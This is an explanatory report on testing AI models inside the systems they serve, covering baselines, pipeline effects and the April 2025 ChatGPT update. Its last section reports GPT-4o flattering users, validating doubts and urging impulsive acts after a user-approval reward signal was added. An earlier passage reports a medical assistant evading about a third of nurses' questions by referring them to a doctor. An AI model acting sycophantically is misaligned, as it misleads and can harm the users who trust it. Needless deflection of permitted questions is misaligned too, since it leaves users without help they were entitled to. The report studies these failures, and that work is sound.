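# Testing an AI model's effects inside the system it serves, and recording a baseline to monitor against

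## What it means to test a model inside its system

Developers usually test an AI model by itself, running it on a fixed set of examples and counting how many it gets right. Testing a model inside its system means connecting it to the software, people and rules it will work with, then measuring what changes there. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose an accounts office installs a model that flags invoices likely to contain a mistake. On old invoices, the model finds 95 of every 100 mistakes and seldom flags a correct invoice. But the office's software sends out payments at midnight and runs the model at 2 a.m., so every invoice it flags has already been paid. The clerks spend their mornings chasing refunds, so they have less time to check new invoices and let more wrong payments through than before. Retesting the model on old invoices would not reveal the problem,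 because its accuracy has not changed.

The trial on old invoices is a *component test*, a test of one part alone. The *system* is the model together with the software, people, rules and institutions that supply its input and act on its output. Here it includes the payment schedule, the clerks and the suppliers. A *downstream effect* is any change the model causes beyond its own output, whether in other software, a user's behavior, a decision or an outcome in the world. The lost checking time and the extra wrong payments are both downstream effects.

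Researchers often use the word "system" more narrowly than this report does. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean a trained model plus any later fine-tuning and filters, ready to go into a product. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a model within an application. Neither definition mentions the people who act on the output, so a "system-level" test in this literature may leave them out.

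### The recommendation in ABOUT ML

Partnership on AI, an organisation whose partners include technology companies, nonprofits and academic groups, publishes the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine-learning systems. In its discussion of evaluation, the guide recommends that, when testing a model, developers take the broader system into account, test the model's downstream effects, and record the effects they anticipate "as a baseline to evaluate against on an ongoing basis". An *anticipated effect* is a downstream effect that the people responsible predicted and wrote down before deployment. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the repeated measurement that follows release.

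Partnership on AI warns developers not to rely only on testing each part before assembly, however thoroughly they do it. Models that each pass their own tests may work badly together, so developers still have to test how their errors interact. Connecting models also changes latency, the delay before a result arrives, and a slower result may be less useful. Documentation can also be wrong about the combined system. For example, one team may write that the system keeps no logs while an upstream team is keeping them.

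Partnership on AI released a draft of the guide, "version 0", in 2019, drawing together existing research. Version 1.0 was out by mid-2021. The editors were Alice Xiang, Deb Raji, Jingying Yang and Christine Custis. Partnership on AI also credits the inventors of several earlier documentation formats, a steering committee from its partner organisations, members of the public who sent comments, and panels of people outside the field, including a rideshare driver and a medical student.

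The recommendation carries some authority because it had so many contributors, but it is advice, and nobody had tested it at the time. It takes up two sentences in a chapter of "preliminary" suggestions. Partnership on AI planned to test its suggestions in pilots (limited deployments on real cases, run to decide whether to go further) and to call something a best practice only once it had enough evidence. The sample questions beneath the recommendation are weaker than the recommendation. They cover the test data, the method, the results and any bias or safety risk the developers know of. A developer could answer all of them without stating an expected effect, its size or a date for checking it, and so still have no baseline. Other groups have designed formats for recording expected effects.

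### Three things called a baseline

A *baseline* is a dated record of measured or expected values, made before a change and used for comparison with later measurements. In the ABOUT ML recommendation, the baseline is a forecast, but many engineers would take the word to mean the measured state before the change. People who run experiments sometimes use it for a *comparison group*, which is a set of cases handled without the model or the change, from which they estimate what would have happened anyway. A comparison group runs alongside the change, so it is not strictly a record made beforehand.

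The choice of comparison matters a good deal. Suppose the accounts office moves its model ahead of the midnight payment run. The share of payments with an error falls from 10% in the quarter before the move to 8% in the quarter after. The project team had forecast 5%. The error rate also falls from 10% to 8% at a sister office that never had the model, because a large supplier has switched to a clearer invoice form.

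| Baseline | Its value | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured state before the change | 10% | 8 − 10 = −2 points | Errors fell by a fifth |
| Written forecast | 5% | 8 − 5 = +3 points | The office got two of the five points it expected |
| Comparison group | 10%, then 8% | (8 − 10) − (8 − 10) = 0 | The model made no difference |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but only the comparison group isolates the model's effect. This assumes that, without the model, the first office's error rate would have changed by the same amount as the sister office's. The sister office's starting value matters too. If its error rate had fallen from 12% to 8%, the calculation would be (8 − 10) − (8 − 12) = +2 points, and the model would look harmful. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. If a wave of bad invoices had pushed the sister office from 10% up to 13% while the first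 office stayed at 10%, the first office's records would show no change, although the model had apparently held errors down by three points.

Writing down a forecast lets an office define in advance what would count as a disappointment, though it cannot establish what caused the result. An office that forecast 5% and got 8% has to account for the three-point difference, and in looking for the reason it may discover, say, that clerks dismiss half the flags unread. Without a forecast, it might well have celebrated 8%. The forecast doesn't determine whether 8% is acceptable. Someone has to choose that standard, which Weidinger and colleagues call a "normative baseline", the level at which people judge a system good, fair or safe enough.

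Any of these comparisons can show a difference that is due to chance. If the office made 500 payments in each quarter, error rates of 10% and 8% mean 50 errors and 40. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear about one time in four. With 10,000 payments a quarter, it would almost never appear by chance. So a usable baseline needs to include the number of cases as well as the percentage.

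Baselines also become outdated because of *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between its predictions and outcomes. A new supplier's invoice layout is drift in the inputs. If the vendor updates the model, its behaviour may drift. If a tax rule changes, an invoice that used to be correct may now be a mistake, which changes the relation between flags and true errors. Each of these changes makes last year's 10% a worse guide to what would happen today without the model. A comparison group that undergoes the same changes stays informative for longer, provided the office can handle some cases without the model. For models that stay in use, Partnership on AI suggests deciding in advance what will trigger action. For instance, a set amount of change in the data could trigger a new evaluation, or an update could be due when a metric reaches a set level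 or a year has passed, whichever comes first.

### From capability to effects in use

The ABOUT ML recommendation doesn't specify which downstream effects a developer should look for. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to sort these effects, based on an idea from safety engineering. An older approach in that field checked each component of a plant or process for ways it might fail and judged the whole by the sum of those checks. That approach developed in industries that handle hazardous materials under tightly constrained conditions. It works poorly where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

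Their framework has three layers, which they explain using misinformation as an example. Evaluation of *capability* covers the model and its technical parts, including how often it produces false statements. Evaluation of *human interaction* covers the people who use the model or meet its output, including whether they believe the false statements and whether labelling the text as synthetic helps. Evaluation of *systemic impact* covers the wider setting, such as public trust in shared media, which depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. A capability score alone therefore can't show how many people a model will mislead. A model that is rarely wrong, but whose users have stopped checking, may mislead more people than one that is often wrong but whose users check everything.

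Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. Systemic impact is the hardest to measure because societies and economies are noisy and some effects appear only at large scale. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the direct impacts may stay unknown until after deployment, and suggest that forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give a first indication. This first indication is close to what Partnership on AI wanted developers to record.

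Most evaluators worked on capability. The DeepMind group collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found few tests of human interaction or systemic impact. It attributed this partly to developers, whose published evaluations at the launch of large models dealt mainly with capability. Whether the imbalance has since shrunk is hard to establish. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and found the developers' reporting on social impact sparse and often superficial. But they deliberately left out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in trust, inequality or labour, reasoning that developers of general-purpose models often don't know enough about particular uses to evaluate these effects. This is a reasonable limit for a survey, but it leaves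 little evidence on downstream effects.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that producing the missing evidence requires different methods and a separate community. They sort effects by how far they are from the model. First-order effects are its immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term impacts that may follow deployment, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Benchmarks, the standard fixed tests of model performance, measure only first-order effects. To measure second-order effects, they recommend field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI product over several sessions, for days or weeks, under partly controlled conditions. Evaluators assign participants at random, keep them unaware of which version they have where possible, and study both the model's outputs and what people do next.

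*Reality Check* also has a planning step that resembles the three baselines. Before any testing, evaluators and the people concerned describe the current state, their goals and a counterfactual (an estimate of what would otherwise happen). However, this counterfactual is a world without the evaluation, whereas the accounts office would need to imagine one without the model. A plan that followed the text literally could therefore omit the most important comparison. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no experiment, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that feedback from thousands of testers does not automatically produce knowledge about democracy, education or the workforce.

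Some evidence that field tests lead to different results comes from a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST tested seven AI applications from five organisations with scripted prompts, with people trying to break the application, and with people using it for ordinary tasks (the field test). NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. From scripted prompts to the field test, the score rose from 0.72 to 2.36 for a travel planner and from 2.29 to 4.29 for an application for discussing television series without revealing the plot, but fell from 6.30 to 2.80 for a meal planner.

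Part of the difference could come from how the scores are calculated, because the field score averages in the users' own ratings and the scripted score has none. But the pattern holds on the expert annotators' labels alone. From the scripted test to the field test, the travel planner goes from 0.72 to 3.06, the television application from 2.29 to 3.58 and the meal planner from 6.30 to 3.56. The meal planner's scripted prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which ordinary users may seldom make. NIST cautions against comparing one application with another, since each did a different task, and three examples from a pilot cannot establish how large such gaps usually are. They do make it hard to assume that a scripted score errs on the safe side. The field test also did not measure real consequences. Testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended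 meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft, continues this work with a method for building assessments to fit each organisation's goals.

Two proposals from 2026 turn the argument of *Reality Check* into procedures. One of them, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), sets out six stages, from recording what people expect of a system to monitoring it in use. In its example of a school chatbot, teachers and school leaders worry about over-reliance, evaluators choose something observable to measure it (how often a teacher reviews the quizzes the chatbot writes), and later monitoring tracks the same concern. This is perhaps the closest thing to a routine for carrying out the ABOUT ML recommendation, and its design choices include comparison groups. However, the example has no data and no figure for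 how many unreviewed quizzes the school expects, so it contains a specific concern but not yet a forecast that could prove wrong.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes an institution, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University, to carry the cost of this testing, which most organisations could not afford alone. The paper's central idea is "user entropy", Waters's term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers, work around a tool or give up on it. FRAME would measure this variety, which benchmarks remove as noise. Large panels of people would work through realistic tasks with a commercial AI product in an online "testing sandbox" and report what they did with the output, while automated scripts ran the same tasks without a person. FRAME would then use human-grounded scoring and a language model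 to sort both sets of sessions by the same rules. A transport company, for example, could learn which steps in routing or customer notification run safely without a dispatcher and which still need one. A "metrics hub" would publish indicators such as rates of use, rework and abandonment.

FRAME is still a plan. The paper reports no trial results, and the formulas for its indicators are still to come. FRAME also has two weaknesses as a test of downstream effects. First, to protect private data, it would recreate workplaces inside the sandbox instead of observing real ones, so a midnight payment run would cause trouble in the test only if somebody had thought to include it. Second, the scripted sessions cannot serve as a comparison group, because they use the AI product just as the panels do. The difference between the two measures how people affect the product's performance, not whether those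 people would have managed just as well without it. Schwartz and Waters say that FRAME will draw on quasi-experimental designs, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Such a design could provide the missing comparison, but they do not describe one.

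## A vision pipeline in which a better part made the whole worse

The accounts office lost money because a model conflicted with a payment schedule. Similar trouble can arise within software alone, and repairing a faulty part can cause it. Suppose a program averages the readings of two thermometers in a room. One reads 2 degrees too high and the other 2 degrees too low, so at 20 degrees they show 22 and 18, and the average is right. If a technician repairs the first thermometer, it shows 20, the other still shows 18, and the average drops to 19.

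Retraining the program on readings taken at known temperatures would solve this. The program would learn to add 1 to the average, or to ignore the second thermometer. Either works because the errors are constant and the readings still contain everything the program needs. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for cases that retraining does not fix, and found some in a pipeline that detects cars and pedestrians.

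### What counts as a self-defeating improvement

Wu and colleagues treat a machine-learning system as a graph. Each node is a model, and an arrow from model *v* to model *w* means that *w* takes *v*'s output as part of its input. Model *v* is then *upstream* of *w*, and *w* is *downstream* of *v*. The arrows never form a loop. Each model has its own fixed test and a test loss, ℓ, that measures its errors, so lower is better.

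Now the developers replace *v* with a new version, *v′*. They retrain *w* on the new outputs, using the same learning algorithm, and get *w′*. The replacement is a *self-defeating improvement* if

ℓ(*v′*) ≤ ℓ(*v*), but ℓ(*w′*) > ℓ(*w*)

for at least one downstream model *w*. The new part passes its own component test, and something that depends on it still gets worse after every chance to adapt. The thermometers fail this definition, because retraining brings the error back to zero.

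### Where the extra error comes from

To explain how retraining can fail, Wu and colleagues compare the trained model *w* with three ideal ones. The first, *w\**, is the best predictor anyone could build for the downstream task. The second, *w†*, is the best predictor that has to work from *v*'s output. The third, written here as *w‡*, also has to work from *v*'s output, and it must belong to the family of models the developers have chosen, such as classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. If ℓ(*w*∘*v*) is the expected loss when *w* runs on *v*'s output, the avoidable error splits into three terms:

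ℓ(*w*∘*v*) − ℓ(*w\**) = [ℓ(*w†*∘*v*) − ℓ(*w\**)] + [ℓ(*w‡*∘*v*) − ℓ(*w†*∘*v*)] + [ℓ(*w*∘*v*) − ℓ(*w‡*∘*v*)]

The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel. The last two columns of the table give invented values, in percentage points, for an update that improves one term and worsens another by more.

| Term | What it measures | With *v* | With *v′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream error (first bracket) | What *v*'s output has lost that the task needs | 3 | 2 |
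| Downstream approximation error (second) | What the chosen family of models cannot express | 3 | 6 |
| Downstream estimation error (third) | What training failed to find with limited data | 1 | 1 |
| Total | Avoidable error of the downstream model | 7 | 9 |

Upstream error can grow because the upstream test penalises the wrong mistakes or concentrates on the wrong cases. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs may improve at this by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies breeds then receives less detail about each dog, and retraining it cannot restore what is missing.

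The other two terms can grow even when *v′* supplies better information. In one of the paper's illustrations, *v* predicts a position on a plane for each example, and *w* divides the positions into two classes with a straight line. The improved model, *v′*, places the points closer to their true positions, but only a curve can separate the true positions, so the approximation error grows. In another illustration, *w* can fit curves but has only six labelled training examples. The improved positions require a more complicated curve, and six examples are too few to learn it, so the estimation error grows.

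A downstream model with two upstream models, *u* and *v*, can suffer in one more way. Let *v_u* be the best possible partner for *u*, meaning the version of *v* that would help the downstream task most given what *u* supplies. With *w†* as the best downstream model for whichever pair feeds it, the upstream error splits again:

upstream error = [ℓ(*w†*∘(*u*, *v*)) − ℓ(*w†*∘(*u*, *v_u*))] + [ℓ(*w†*∘(*u*, *v_u*)) − ℓ(*w\**)]

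The first bracket is the *upstream compatibility error*, the extra error from pairing *u* with *v* instead of with its best match. The second is the *excess upstream error*, which remains even when *u* is paired with its best match. Updating *u* changes its best match, so *v* can become a poor match even if it stays the same.

Suppose the accounts office runs two automatic checks on 100 invoices and pays only those that both approve. Check *u* wrongly approves 10 bad invoices and check *v* wrongly approves 5 different ones. No bad invoice gets both approvals, so the office pays none of them. The vendor then replaces *u* with a version that makes the same decisions as *v*. The first check now makes 5 errors instead of 10, but the whole system makes 5 instead of 0. The compatibility error has also risen from 0 to 5, and retraining the rule that combines the checks would not help, because the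 five bad invoices now get the same two approvals as the good ones.

Wu and colleagues illustrate a case like this one, and another in which two models make opposite errors, as the thermometers do. In the second case, the correction does lasting damage because the two models pass on only a yes or a no, and the downstream model had relied on the pattern of their errors. Wu and colleagues admit that both cases may seem contrived. They give advertising as an example of where such dependence could occur in practice, since one model predicts clicks, another predicts purchases, and nobody can purchase without clicking first.

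### Cars and pedestrians

The experiment used KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, and a pipeline like one a self-driving car might contain. The pipeline starts with a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras. The upstream model estimates *disparity*, the sideways shift of each point between the left image and the right. Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so nearer points shift more. A fixed program turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and two detectors use the cloud and the images to draw boxes around cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two designs for each detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

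The old upstream model was trained to minimise error in depth, and the new one to minimise error in disparity. When tested on disparity, the new model had a loss of 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one. The new model had an advantage because it was trained on the quantity the test measured. A team that tested depth instead might not have called it an improvement.

The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. The pedestrian scores cover only people within 20 metres.

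| Task and detector | 3D boxes, old → new | Seen from above, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.53 → 34.20 | 34.09 → 38.83 |
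| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby people only | 44.10 → 46.14 | 51.84 → 53.99 |

For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. If the camera constant is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 and a car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. Underestimating the disparity by 1 puts the first car about a quarter of a metre too far away and the second more than 4 metres too far. Training a model to minimise depth error therefore puts more weight on distant points than training it to minimise disparity error. The test results fit this explanation. The new model has a lower loss within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32), but a higher loss from 20 to 40 metres (1.20 against 1.11) and beyond 40 metres (1.20 against 1.12). (The paper's caption states the reverse, but the numbers agree with its main text.) Most cars in the scenes are fairly far away, so the new model is better at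 the distances that matter least for detecting cars.

The same explanation cannot account for the pedestrian results, since the new model is better within 20 metres and only people within 20 metres count towards the score. Wu and colleagues suspected that, because the pedestrian detector was trained on people at every distance, the new model's noisier points for distant people made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they trained the detector only on nearby people, the new upstream model gave the higher score with both detector designs. So the detector had previously failed to use the new model's better information. The restricted training only roughly restored Point-RCNN's original score, giving 34.20 with the new model, against 34.42 with the old model and full training. Frustum PointNet gained about three points on the same comparison.

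The diagnosis for pedestrians is better supported than the one for cars, because changing the training set reversed the pedestrian result. Nobody ran a comparable test for cars. The car scores also fell by only about one point each, and the paper gives no error bars. Chance in training could therefore explain part of the drop, although all four scores fell.

Wu and colleagues also fed the detectors the true disparities, which raised Point-RCNN's score for cars to 68.06. A team could have used that figure to write down a rough forecast before the update. If removing the whole loss of 1.28 raises the score by about 28 points, removing 0.07 of it should raise the score by about 1.5. Instead, the score fell by 1.16, even though the update passed its component test.

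### Earlier accounts of entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the general problem and calls it *entanglement*. A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. The paper summarizes this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to settings and training data as well as inputs. It warns that a model may have adjusted to a badly calibrated input, so silently correcting that input can make the model perform worse. Improving one model in a group can also lower the group's accuracy if that model's remaining errors coincide more closely with those of the others. The paper argues from experience and reports no measurements of these effects.

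In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured how improving each component affected a system that writes captions for images. The first component lists words for what is in the picture, the second composes captions from those words without access to the picture, and the third picks the best caption. Building better components would have taken too long, so the researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output by hand and ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrections. Other workers then judged the captions for 1,000 images.

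Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the word list alone raised this to 68.0%, correcting the composed captions alone to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice alone to 73.6%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice.

Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers fixed only the verbs in the word list, the share fell to 57.1%, though that is a difference of just seven images. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word list wrongly included "computer". Removing the word made the caption worse, because the second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the later components after each correction, so failures like this one might have had the same cause as the failure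 in the thermometer example. Wu and colleagues ruled out that explanation by retraining.

### Pipelines of language models

Many developers now build pipelines from language models, and the parts pass text to each other instead of disparities. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a retriever searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, the generator, which writes the answer. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested such a pipeline for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The pipeline runs offline on a phone and draws on 87 clinical guidance documents.

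Ren replaced the retriever with a better one and tested both the retriever and the full system's answers on 312 nurse-written cases from a Kenyan collection. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, rose from 0.270 to 0.396. Ren then used a language model, checked beforehand against physicians' judgements, to estimate the share of key facts in an expert's answer that each response contained. That share was 0.125 with the old retriever, 0.126 with the new one, and 0.178 with no retrieval at all.

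The generator evaded about a third of the questions by telling the nurse to see a doctor, which could have hidden any benefit. Ren rewrote the generator's instructions, cutting evasions to 3%, and repeated the comparison. Answers improved in all three setups, but the order stayed the same, with scores of 0.268 for the old retriever, 0.279 for the new one and 0.328 for no retriever.

Rerankers, which re-sort the retrieved passages before the generator receives them, did no better. Two of them raised precision on Ren's retrieval benchmark from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79. On the Kenyan cases, precision was only 0.24 to 0.28, and the share of key facts stayed at 0.12. Here the gain disappeared when the questions changed, before the passages reached the generator, and Ren left the rerankers out of the product.

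Ren mainly blames the small generator, which makes poor use of the passages it receives. A mismatch between the two tests may contribute, since a passage on the right topic raises precision even if it lacks the facts needed for the answer. The answers stayed level when the retriever improved, and Ren didn't retrain the generator, so this isn't strictly a self-defeating improvement. Two runs of the same configuration scored 0.126 and 0.139, so a difference of 0.001 isn't meaningful, but the gap between retrieval and no retrieval is several times larger than that noise. All the evidence comes from benchmarks because a planned field test did not go ahead.

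The pattern extends beyond one phone app. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tests five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four retrieval methods. Retrieval usually adds only one or two points, and the methods differ little. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) offers a reason why a better retriever might even do harm. The irrelevant passages a strong retriever returns tend to resemble relevant ones, so they mislead the generator more than a weak retriever's mistakes do.

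Upgrading the model in one part of a pipeline often does improve the whole. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied six pipelines with a total of 20 *agents*, each a language model with its own role. They replaced one agent's model at a time with each of five others and scored the whole pipeline. Of the 100 upgrades, 89 raised the pipeline's score, 3 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. The largest gain was 27.3 percentage points and the largest loss was 1.4, so some of the losses may be noise. All eight losses came from upgrading the agent that combines several candidate answers. However, Mao and colleagues started from a small model with a lot of room for improvement, and they did not test whether each replacement was better at its agent's own job. Their experiment therefore shows that stronger models usually help, but not that improving a part's own performance usually improves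 the whole.

How much an upgrade helps depends heavily on which part of the system is upgraded. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports how a coordinating model that delegates work to helper models scored on GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks. Enlarging the helpers from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters lowered the score from 22.4 to 21.2, and enlarging them to 32 billion raised it to 23.6. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) describes a four-part pipeline for retail customer service in which the part that chooses a tool contributed most to failures. Correcting that part made the pipeline perform worse, while correcting the first part, which rewrites the customer's request, made it perform better. The proposed explanation is that later parts adapt to the characteristic errors of earlier ones. If that is right, the thermometer problem also occurs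 in pipelines whose parts exchange text.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect from giving one stage of a pipeline more information. Each stage received only the previous stage's message, and one message left out part of a mathematics problem. Showing the original problem again to the stage after the omission helped. On the MATH-500 benchmark, showing it to the stage before the omission lowered accuracy with all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. On a second benchmark, it lowered accuracy with only three of the seven.

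Bu and colleagues also wrote down predictions before running some of their tests, as Partnership on AI recommends for downstream effects. They had a rule for predicting which stage would benefit from seeing the problem again, and they sealed seven predictions before trying it on two new pipelines. Four of the predictions separated their rule from a simpler rival. Their rule lost to the rival on three of these, and the fourth test was void. They counted the rule as refuted and now measure each stage separately. Without the sealed predictions, they could easily have adjusted the rule afterwards and kept it.

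### Training and testing the whole pipeline at once

These failures might result from working on the parts separately. Training the car pipeline as a single unit would probably have prevented the loss in car detection, because the detector's errors would have fed back into the upstream model, which would have learned to be accurate at the distances where most cars are. Using one model for the whole job can work better still. Bu and colleagues found that gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call, but 15.0% through a four-stage pipeline in which each stage received only the previous message. Letting every stage see the problem raised the pipeline's score to 55.5%.

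But joint training is often not an option. A cloud provider may own one of the models, teams may retrain theirs on different schedules, and one upstream model may serve hundreds or thousands of others. Joint training also doesn't settle conflicts between tasks. In the KITTI pipeline, the car detector needs accuracy far away and the pedestrian test counts only people nearby, so somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each.

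Pipelines of language models add a technical obstacle. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each part would alter the final error, but *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, explains that the components of these pipelines don't allow that calculation. Some developers instead have a language model criticize the final answer and pass the criticism back through the pipeline. The criticism can reach the wrong part, and *TextResNet* (2026) documents cases in which a downstream mistake led to a change in an upstream component that had been correct.

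Even where the parts can be trained jointly, they may not improve together. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) compares three ways of jointly training a retriever and a generator. On two datasets, one method produced a better retriever but worse answers than the simplest method. The paper's own method improved both, so a team would have to measure the answers to know whether its joint training had improved them.

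The case for end-to-end testing is stronger. Wu and colleagues found the problem this way, and a team that ran the detectors before release would have seen the scores fall. The main difficulty is cost. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on their fullest test of three components and 1,000 images. If each component has an old and a new version, three components make 8 combinations and ten make 1,024. *Optimas* (2025) tries to reduce the number of full runs by learning a separate score for each component that tracks the whole system's result.

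Testing one change at a time takes less work, but it can reject a good change. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* that a system often performs better when each of its parts does, but they also give an example where changing one model at a time fails to find the best combination. In a two-step task, one model finds an entry in a table and another solves the sum it contains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was perfect at finding the entry but failed the sums, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the other way round. If a pipeline starts with Gemini finding the entry and Claude solving the sum, replacing Gemini with Claude makes the first step perfect but leaves the final answer wrong, so an end-to-end test shows no gain until the second model is replaced too.

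The opposite happened in the ChatGPT update of April 2025, when changes that looked good individually failed when combined. An end-to-end test also covers only the outputs that somebody knows to measure. Sculley and colleagues warned of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without telling its owners. If a third team had been using the KITTI disparities to detect cyclists without the owners' knowledge, neither detector's score would have reflected the update's effect on cyclist detection.

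## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Developers can test a complete system before release and still miss a harm that none of their tests measures. This happened to OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's main account of the incident, describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier.

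OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement beforehand. Staff monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

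### The checks before release

An update to ChatGPT combines many small changes. OpenAI tests them separately, merges them into one model and then reviews the merged model. The April review therefore already tested the changes in combination, and it had four parts.

*Offline evaluations* run the model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness to users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but OpenAI later concluded that the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

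In the spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the new version and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. None explicitly flagged sycophancy in this update. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Someone who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan and hopes for praise is not malicious, so these tests had little bearing on the problem. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI gives no separate safety result for this update, but the update presumably passed, since a model normally reaches the final check only after the safety checks.

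That last check was a small *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI then released the update because its numbers were good, despite the unease of a few experts, and has since called that decision wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considers it the biggest mistake in the episode. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, and one incident can't establish how reliable such warnings are. If testers feel something is slightly off in half of all updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, the feeling is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had such concerns or how often those updates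 turned out fine, and both would be worth recording for every release.

### How the changes may have combined

A *reward signal* is a score for a model's reply, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

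The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

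A hypothetical example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. After any one change, the frank reply still leads by 2.5 points, so a team that tested each change alone would find a frank model every time. After any two changes, the frank reply leads by 1 point. After all three, the flattering reply leads by half a point, and training starts to favour it.

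OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI's account doesn't include the obvious experiment, which would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure how sycophantic each version is. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The role of the thumbs ratings is also a little unclear. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on them in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first statement, OpenAI described such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only this particular signal, or the weight OpenAI gave it, was new.

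### Why approval was a poor stand-in

An A/B test has a comparison group, so it can isolate an update's effect on whatever it measures. Users may well have liked the new version, as OpenAI's test indicated, but their approval was a poor measure of how the model affected them.

One reason is that users may rate a reply before they see the results of following it. Suppose a man quarrels with his manager and asks ChatGPT whether he should resign that night. He may immediately give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises his courage, but he discovers the consequences of resigning weeks later, when nobody asks him to rate the reply again.

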